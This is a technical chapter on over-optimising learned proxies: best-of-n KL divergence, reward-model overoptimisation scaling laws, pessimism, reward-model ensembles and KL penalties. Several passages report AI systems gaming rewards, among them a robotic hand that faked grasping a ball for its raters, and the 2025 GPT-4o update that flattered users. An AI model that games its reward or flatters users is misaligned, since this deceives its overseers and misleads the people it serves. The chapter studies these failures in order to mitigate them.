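Researchers often describe search strength by how far the new policy has moved from the old one. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before the search and $\pi$ the policy after it, the KL divergence is

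$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right].$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-$n$ selection we can calculate it without knowing anything about the answers. Let $u$ be the proportion of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The log ratio in the definition is therefore $\log n + (n-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$. This gives

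$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

provided that no two answers get exactly the same score.

| Number of answers, $n$ | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Each extra nat eventually requires about 2.7 times as many answers, so best-of-$n$ selection can't move far from the original policy with a practical number of answers. The density $nu^{n-1}$ also never exceeds $n$, so selection makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. If the training examples came from the original policy, $C$ in the coverage bound is therefore at most $n$, and the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows.

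### The rise and fall of the true reward

The best-known measurements of over-strong search come from language models trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then use the reward model to choose answers or to train the language model further by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Checking whether people prefer the new answers takes many more human comparisons.

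Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked them with the gold model. All the models were related to GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

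At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. As the search got stronger, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero before any search, two curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

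The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. In each curve, $\alpha$ produces the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at $n = 256$, the gain would not disappear completely until $n$ exceeded 200 million. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. It returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, which a long training run can reach.

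Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. As they note, the reinforcement-learning curve can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same improvement. Changes to a policy that don't affect its score still increase the KL divergence. Two methods with the same KL divergence may therefore have optimised the score to different degrees. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

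Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than guessing. The size of the language model made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

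The fall also shows that the noise in the proxy was not both normally distributed and independent of quality, or the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might give high scores to very long answers, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They expected no adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

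*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in newer methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The true reward was again a stand-in, this time how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, still treat over-optimisation as unsolved, and note that averaging several reward models helps but takes a lot of computation.

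### How much search a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given question with probability $p$. A dataset contains $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and the new policy may move at most $K$ nats from the original one, which was chosen without any information about rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

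$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof gives two limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. The original policy chooses independently of reward, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality, a shift of $K$ nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, for every positive $t$. This bound is lowest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For best-of-256 selection with an exact reward model, the limit is $3.02\sigma$, while the actual average gain is about $2.82\sigma$.

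The second limit comes from the data and holds however the reward model is fitted. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which on average no more than $2pM$ suit the question. The dataset contains no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the comparisons would show which of the $2pM$ suitable answers has the highest value, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, as in the optimiser's curse.

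The next table gives the limit from the data if 1 per cent of answers suit each question. The last two columns show where the two limits meet.

| Comparisons, $M$ | Largest possible gain | KL budget that allows it, in nats | Equivalent best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47σ | 3.0 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | 5.3 | 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 | 54,000 |

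This is why the budget $K$ should grow only with $\log M$. If the budget is smaller, the search can't use all the information in the comparisons, but if it is larger, the data still limit the gain and the search moves further towards answers that a real reward model may overrate. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies adding at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, to the budget. In best-of-$n$ selection, $K$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so the number of answers can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

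Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain of this order is achievable. Their construction compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which gives a complete ranking. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is then within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the upper limit. The theory doesn't give an exact budget, because the two limits leave a range and nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. It also doesn't reproduce the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The upper limit levels off once the data run out, and a reward model that made the best possible use of the comparisons would lose nothing from further search, so the fall has to come from errors that real reward models make.

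Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per question, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then, using 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, they found each proxy's highest average gold score across all search strengths.

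Without noise in the labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of the variation in that highest score. With random errors that reversed about a third of the labels, the figure was 94.7 to 96.3 per cent. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted far worse, accounting for 57 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy without noise. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted clearly better than $\log M$ only for the larger proxies without noise. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well with or without noise. Either way, the returns are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

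The experiment supports the formula for the height of the peak better than it supports the advice about $K$. The fits are to the peak gold score, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak using gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do. They increased $M$ by adding new questions, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results may not hold for someone who collects more comparisons on the same questions.

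### When the gold standard is also a proxy

In both experiments the gold model defined the true reward, so the goal gap was zero by construction. The curves show only the model gap, which is the difference between a proxy and the gold model whose labels it learned from. A gold model is a stand-in for people and was trained on their judgements of answers. Those judgements may differ from what the people needed.

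Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people judging it saw the result they wanted, even though it hadn't happened, as the owner of the SmartVault would. A larger reward model, or a hundred times as many judgements of the same kind, would have predicted their approval more accurately and still rewarded the same trick. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. If the goal gap in people's judgements grows with search strength, the real benefit could peak before the gold score does, and neither experiment could have detected this.

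A goal gap appeared in a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, in 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In an explanation published on 2 May, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is the company's own diagnosis, and because the update combined several changes, the diagnosis doesn't show how much of the flattery came from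 the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests found no serious problem, and users in small live trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The live trials couldn't show whether the model was too flattering, because people who enjoy flattery will also say they like a model that provides it.

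## Lowering the score where the model may be wrong

An analyst who can't correct a model's errors may still know roughly where they are likely to be large. Pessimism means using that knowledge to rank actions by a cautious estimate of their value instead of the best guess. This helps only with the model gap. In the call centre example, a cautious forecast would still have been a forecast of closed calls, so it wouldn't have shown that the hurried script solves fewer problems.

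Let $\sigma(a)$ be an estimate of how far off the prediction for action $a$ is likely to be, and let $\kappa$ be a number that the analyst picks to set the degree of caution. The lower confidence bound is

$$L(a) = \hat f(a) - \kappa\,\sigma(a),$$

and a pessimistic analyst chooses the action with the highest $L$.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Suppose the true value of every action lies within $\kappa\sigma(a)$ of its prediction. Write $a_L$ for the action with the highest lower bound and $b$ for any action we want to compare it with. Then

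$$f(a_L) \;\ge\; L(a_L) \;\ge\; L(b) \;=\; \hat f(b) - \kappa\sigma(b) \;\ge\; f(b) - 2\kappa\sigma(b).$$

The first step holds because no true value is below its lower bound, and the second because $a_L$ has the highest lower bound. The last step holds because the prediction for $b$ is at most $\kappa\sigma(b)$ below the true value.

The action $a_L$ is therefore at most $2\kappa\sigma(b)$ worse than $b$, however uncertain the model is about $a_L$ or the thousands of untried actions. If $b$ is a well-measured baseline, $\sigma(b)$ is small, so $a_L$ can't be much worse than current practice.

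The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for $a^*$, the action with the highest prediction:

$$f(a^*) \;\ge\; f(b) - \kappa\sigma(b) - \kappa\sigma(a^*).$$

This bound includes the uncertainty at the chosen action, which is often large because searches tend to move away from the data. Suppose a baseline has a prediction of 4.5 with $\sigma = 0.1$, and a new design has a prediction of 6.0 with $\sigma = 3.0$. With $\kappa = 1$, the new design could be worth as little as 3.0 and the baseline as much as 4.6, so picking the higher prediction could lose 1.6. The pessimistic choice is the baseline, because its lower bound is 4.4 and the new design's is 3.0.

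Subtracting $\kappa\sigma$ can change the ranking of actions, and therefore the choice, only if the model's uncertainty $\sigma$ is larger for some actions than for others.

The guarantee also requires every action's true value to be within its range. With independent, normally distributed errors of known size, $\kappa = 2$ covers any single action about 95 per cent of the time, but with 1,000 actions, about 46 true values will fall outside their ranges. Covering all 1,000 with 95 per cent probability takes a $\kappa$ of about 4.05, and covering a million takes about 5.45.

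Many decisions come in sequences, where each action changes the situation for the next one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the guarantee to policies learned from a fixed log of such sequences. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action in each state and subtracting a penalty $\Gamma$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere. Algorithms that can try new actions often add a similar term instead, to encourage exploration.

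Jin and colleagues split the learned policy's shortfall against the best policy into three parts: overestimates along the learned policy's own path, underestimates along the best policy's path, and any failure to pick the highest-scoring action. Once the penalty is subtracted, no estimate is too high, and none is too low by more than $2\Gamma$. If the policy always takes the highest-scoring action, the shortfall is therefore at most

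$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would meet in $H$ steps. This is the earlier bound $2\kappa\sigma(b)$ with the best policy as $b$. The log must cover the best policy's path well, but it needn't cover any other. For a class of problems with a linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do better, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

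The penalty shouldn't be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based only on the range of possible outcomes as overly pessimistic compared with ones based on how much outcomes vary. Suppose a task has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, and the log contains 400 uses of an action in a given state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the range-based penalty is $100/\sqrt{400} = 5$. If the total score has a standard deviation of 4, the variance-based penalty is $4/\sqrt{400} = 0.2$.

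### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

A Bayesian analyst can use the posterior standard deviation at $a$ as $\sigma(a)$. If the prior is right, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean already gives the best average result, as with shrinkage, so subtracting $\kappa\sigma(a)$ cannot improve that average and may lower it. Subtracting it can still make sense because the prior may be wrong, or because a large loss would hurt more than an equal gain would help.

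Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for a large neural network. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty estimates for reward models, one approach approximates the posterior with a bell curve around the fitted parameters. Another trains the model to predict the variance of people's ratings as well as their mean. That variance measures disagreement between people, not a lack of data. A pessimistic method should penalise a kind of answer that nobody has rated more than an answer that evenly splits a thousand raters, because the average rating of the second is well known.

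An analyst can also measure how unusual an input is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of the form $\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h}$, where $h$ is the list of features that a reward model extracts from an answer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those features in the reference policy's answers. The penalty is large in directions where the reference answers hardly vary. For the fields with correlated fertiliser and water, the penalty is 1.5 if both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 6.7 if fertiliser is 1.5 above and water is 1.5 below.

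The most common method for reward models, according to *RewardUQ*, is an ensemble, a group of models trained with different random seeds and sometimes on different resamples of the data. Where the models disagree, the analyst treats the prediction as uncertain. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and give another 1.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4. The first answer ranks higher by average score (2.0 to 1.5), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (1.4 to −2). The second also ranks higher if the analyst subtracts half the variance from the average, which leaves 0.0 for the first answer and almost 1.5 for the second.

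Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula. If $r$ is the uncertain reward for an answer, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and one close to zero gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of the expansion gives the variance penalty.

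### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement is a useful warning only if the models make different mistakes, and in the farm example with the straight-line yield model, they don't. Suppose the analyst has exact yields from 100 fields with doses between 20 and 60, and fits many straight lines, each to a random resample of the fields. At a dose of 160, the lines predict a yield of 9.13 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The true yield is 2.0, so every line is too high by about 7, around 90 times the standard deviation. With $\kappa = 2$, the lower bound at 160 is 8.97, still the highest of any dose. The analyst would need a $\kappa$ of about 62 for the search to choose a lower dose.

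The spread shows how much the line would change with a different sample of fields. Every model in the ensemble is a straight line, so the spread can't show whether yield follows one. A Bayesian posterior over straight lines has the same weakness.

Adding a different kind of model would help, though adding more lines wouldn't. A quadratic curve fitted to the same fields predicts 2.0 at a dose of 160. If the analyst scores each dose by the lower of the two predictions, the highest score is at 80, which is the best dose. This works because one of the models happens to have the right shape, which an analyst can't count on.

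### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. The main proxies had 44 million parameters and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

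They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. When they scored answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a variance penalty, the gold score never fell. Plain averaging also prevented the fall when the labels were clean, but not when some were reversed. The final gold score was about 30 per cent higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when some were reversed. These gains come at the end of a very strong search, so a developer who stopped a single-proxy search near the peak in the gold score would gain less from the ensemble.

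With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. During training with the reversed labels, the variance of the five models' scores, a measure of their disagreement, grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the average, but only by about 20 per cent when it optimised the average minus a variance penalty.

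Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements instead of a gold model's labels and got less encouraging results. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on people's comparisons. Coste and colleagues' five proxies all started from the same pretrained model. To get more variety, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

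The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For example, the largest ones judged pairs of summaries correctly 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time on both tasks. Models with the same pretraining scored each other's top picks higher than models with different pretraining did, so part of their agreement was shared error.

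Ensembles of five separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than one model. But neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. Policies trained to write factual summaries made them too short, policies trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user, because the models had all learned the same wrong pattern from the same data.

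The two papers are compatible. An ensemble can cancel errors that come from random seeds, which may account for much of the error when a gold model supplies the labels, but not errors that all its members learned from the human data. Eisenstein and colleagues also used larger models to judge most of the results, so they may have missed some shared errors too.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble can also fail because reward models may score from different baselines. People's comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same question, so one model may give two answers 2 and 1 while another gives them 7 and 6. Both models score the first answer one point higher, but the lowest score always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

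*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need fewer computing resources because their members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. Given Eisenstein and colleagues' results, these members probably also share more of their mistakes. In one comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, ensembles with small trainable additions resisted over-optimisation better than those with only separate final layers.

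Duan and colleagues try to get the benefit from a single model. The model breaks each reward into a few non-negative factors and represents the factors and their weights as probability distributions, with a prior that pushes most of them towards zero. They report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that stronger caution in the first stage of training can lead to more reward hacking in the second, rather than less. It studies reasoning models that developers first train offline, holding them close to a reference policy, and then train further on new answers scored by an ensemble of three reward models.

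### Searching for errors in the uncertainty estimate

The lower bound is also a function fitted to data, and the search maximises it. Subtracting the true value gives

$$L(a) - f(a) = e(a) - \kappa\sigma(a),$$

so a high $L$ can come from a prediction that is too high, an uncertainty estimate that is too low, or both. The search favours actions with both problems.

With a small ensemble, some uncertainty estimates will be too low by chance. If five models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of their predictions is less than half its true value about 9 per cent of the time, and less than a quarter about 0.7 per cent of the time. If the penalty is proportional to this standard deviation, roughly 70 of 10,000 candidates would receive less than a quarter of the penalty they should.

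A search that follows the gradient of $L$ can make this worse, because that gradient includes the gradient of $\sigma$, so the search is also drawn towards inputs on which the models agree, whether or not they are right. Goodfellow and colleagues found that altered images usually fooled their averaged digit classifiers, which suggests that several models can be wrong on the same input. Close agreement at the end of a search is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement on a randomly chosen input. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, disagreement stayed low while the policy improved, but the researchers knew it was improving only because they had the gold scores.

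### Training the model to score adversarial inputs low

Trabucco and colleagues build the caution into the learned model, so they don't need a separate uncertainty estimate. During training they repeatedly run their 50-step search on the current model and lower its predictions for the designs they find, many of which are probably overrated. The researchers call the result a conservative objective model. Its loss is

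$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[\hat f(a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(a,y)\sim D}\Big[\big(\hat f(a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of designs that the search finds, $D$ is the dataset, and $y$ is a measured result. The last term is the ordinary squared error. The first term lowers predictions for the designs in $\mu$ and raises them for designs in the data, which keeps the model from underrating everything. A larger $\alpha$ means more caution.

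In a simplified case we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose $\mu$ is fixed and the model can set its prediction for each input separately. If $p$ is the density of the training distribution, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\hat f(a) = f(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right).$$

The reduction grows with the density ratio. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the prediction is 1.8 below the true value for an input that is ten times as common in the search as in the data, and 0.2 above it for an input that the search never reaches. The density ratio always averages at least 1 over the designs that the search finds, so the predictions for them are not too high on average.

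Trabucco and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks under further assumptions, including a limit on how fast the true function changes and a large enough $\alpha$. This guarantee also applies only to an average, so some designs may still be scored too high, and the search could choose one of them. The final search takes the same number of steps as the searches during training, so that it stays where training has made the model's predictions conservative.

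Judged by the best of 128 proposed designs, the conservative model was the top method, or within one standard deviation of it, on four of seven tasks. Its average score, scaled to make the tasks comparable, was 0.985, while the next best method, gradient ascent on an ensemble's average prediction, scored 0.852. Only the conservative model beat the best known design on every task. Its medians, in the next table, are less impressive.

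| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent, one model | Gradient ascent, ensemble average | Gradient ascent, ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
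| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper robot controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.375 |

Conservative training prevented most of the damage on the two robot-body tasks, where both kinds of ensemble helped much less. But its median score was below that of the best known design on three tasks. Someone who could use only one Hopper controller would have done much better to keep the best known one. The conservative model's median score averaged 0.590 over all seven tasks, only slightly above the 0.574 for a method that generates designs directly from a desired score.

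In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025), Dao, Nguyen and colleagues object that a few steps of gradient ascent reach only a small part of the out-of-distribution region, so the model may still overrate designs elsewhere. They add a penalty that limits how much the average prediction changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The penalty can be combined with existing methods, including conservative models, and often improved their results, by up to 9.6 per cent.

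*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) smooths the model's predictions instead of lowering them. Before each step of the search, it adjusts the model so that the prediction changes less steeply around the current design. The method came first on four of six tasks and averaged 1.705, against 1.687 for the runner-up.

Making the model smoother wouldn't have helped the farmer, because a straight line is already smooth. Conservative training would have made the line flatter, but the highest dose would still have scored highest as long as the line rose. Only the limit on the number of steps could have kept the search from reaching that dose.

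### When caution gives up real gains

Critics of pessimism point out that a large enough penalty leads the model to recommend what people already do. As $\kappa$ grows, the penalty outweighs the prediction, and the action with the smallest $\sigma$ scores highest. That is usually the action with the most data, which is often the baseline. Trabucco and colleagues warn that their own method has the same problem, because a large $\alpha$ prevents the search from leaving the dataset.

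Suppose again that the model predicts 4.5 for the baseline, with a $\sigma$ of 0.1, and 6.0 for the new design, but that the new design's $\sigma$ is now 0.8. The true values are 4.4 for the baseline and 5.2 for the new design.

| $\kappa$ | Lower bound, baseline | Lower bound, new design | Choice | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | New design | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.2 | New design | 0.8 |
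| 2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | New design | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | Baseline | 0 |

With $\kappa = 3$, the analyst forgoes a gain of 0.8. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows a loss of up to $2 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ relative to the new design, because the bound depends on that design's own uncertainty. Pessimism therefore protects well against doing worse than a familiar action, but not against missing a better action that nobody has tested.

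The experiments with design tasks show the same drawback: plain gradient ascent had a higher median than the conservative model on the DNA-binding and superconductor tasks. Caution helped when the ordinary model's errors were severe but hurt when they were mild. An analyst working offline may not know which situation applies.

### Setting the caution without new measurements

An analyst who can take new measurements could try several values of $\kappa$ and keep the one that led to the best actions. Yu and colleagues say there is no rule of thumb for choosing such settings offline.

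One option is to choose $\kappa$ so that, say, 95 per cent of held-out errors are smaller than $\kappa\sigma$. This works for ordinary cases but may fail for the unusual ones that a search finds. A harder test holds out extreme cases instead of random ones. On the farm, the analyst could fit the lines only to doses from 20 to 40 and check them at 60. The lines would predict 5.43 with a spread of about 0.014, while the measured yield is 5.00. The error is about 30 times the spread, which would show the analyst that the ensemble's agreement is little evidence of accuracy outside the data. A $\kappa$ based on this test would still be too small for a dose of 160, where the error is about 90 times the spread.

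Trabucco and colleagues set $\alpha$ indirectly. They put all outcomes on a common scale and choose a limit, $\tau$, on how far the average prediction for designs found by the search may exceed the average prediction for the data. During training, $\alpha$ is raised or lowered to keep the difference within that limit. They used $\tau = 0.5$ for all tasks with continuous inputs and $\tau = 2$ for all those with discrete inputs. Reusing these values makes the method easy to apply to a new problem, but the analyst has to assume that they suit that problem.

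The exact value of $\kappa$ may not matter much. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights on the variance penalty worked well, though they needed gold scores to show this. An analyst without such scores can at least calculate the $\kappa$ at which the recommendation changes. In the two-design example, the lower bounds are equal when $\kappa = (6.0-4.5)/(0.8-0.1)$, or about 2.1. The decision then depends on whether the new design's prediction could plausibly be too high by more than about twice its estimated uncertainty, which an engineer who knows the design may be able to judge.

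## Limiting the search and measuring again

Pessimism changes the score that the search maximises. An analyst can also leave the score unchanged and restrict which actions the search may choose, or measure some of the recommended actions before relying on them.

### Staying close to past actions

The simplest restriction is a range limit. On the farm, limiting the search to the observed doses of 20 to 60 lowers the recommendation from 160 to 60. The true yield at 60 is 5.0, compared with 4.4 at the usual dose and 5.2 at the best dose.

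A trust region limits the distance from a known action instead. If the farmer raises the dose by $r$ from the usual 40, the line predicts a gain of $0.04r$, while the true gain is $0.04r - 0.0005r^2$. Any increase of less than 80 is a real improvement. Halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the error to a quarter. Small steps work here because the line has the right slope at the usual dose. For the machine with 10,000 irrelevant settings, the slope itself was wrong, so a smaller step would have reduced the predicted gain, but that gain would still have been false.

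When a model has many inputs, limiting each one to its own range isn't enough, because familiar values can form an unfamiliar combination. Damani and colleagues tried limiting the combination itself, using the density ratio estimated by their classifier. From their measurements of about 5,000 virus shells, they worked out what they would have found by selecting only the 100 designs with the highest predictions among those whose density ratio was below a cutoff. At some cutoffs, the 100 included the best of all the measured designs. A cutoff based on disagreement within an ensemble consistently did worse. Loosening the cutoff too far let in more designs that didn't work, which displaced good ones. An analyst who hadn't measured all 5,000 would have had to guess where to set the cutoff.

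### Penalising departures from a reference policy

For a policy, the usual measure of distance is the KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as current practice or a language model before preference training. Developers often choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat f(a)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of each nat. The best policy is

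$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat f(a)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $\hat f(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\lambda\log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise.

If one action scores $\lambda$ higher than another, the formula multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by $e$, or about 2.7. A large $\lambda$ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, while a $\lambda$ near zero gives nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring action.

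Suppose the reference policy picks a baseline 90 per cent of the time, a better design 9 per cent and an overrated design 1 per cent. Their predicted values are 4.5, 5.5 and 6.0, and their true values are 4.4, 5.2 and 3.0.

| $\lambda$ | Baseline | Better design | Overrated design | Average prediction | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4.61 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 4% | 4.76 | 4.51 |
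| 0.5 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 5.05 | 4.54 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 50% | 41% | 5.61 | 4.23 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 5.97 | 3.13 |

As $\lambda$ falls, the average prediction keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then drops. The penalty slows the search but doesn't distinguish true value from error. Since $\hat f = f + e$, the formula multiplies an action's probability by $\exp(f(a)/\lambda)$ for its true value and by $\exp(e(a)/\lambda)$ for its overestimate. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an overestimate of 3 contributes a factor of about 400.

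### Sampling from the top of a reference distribution

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any single action can become than it is under a reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by predicted value, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With $q = 1$ it copies the reference policy. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the reference policy might take.

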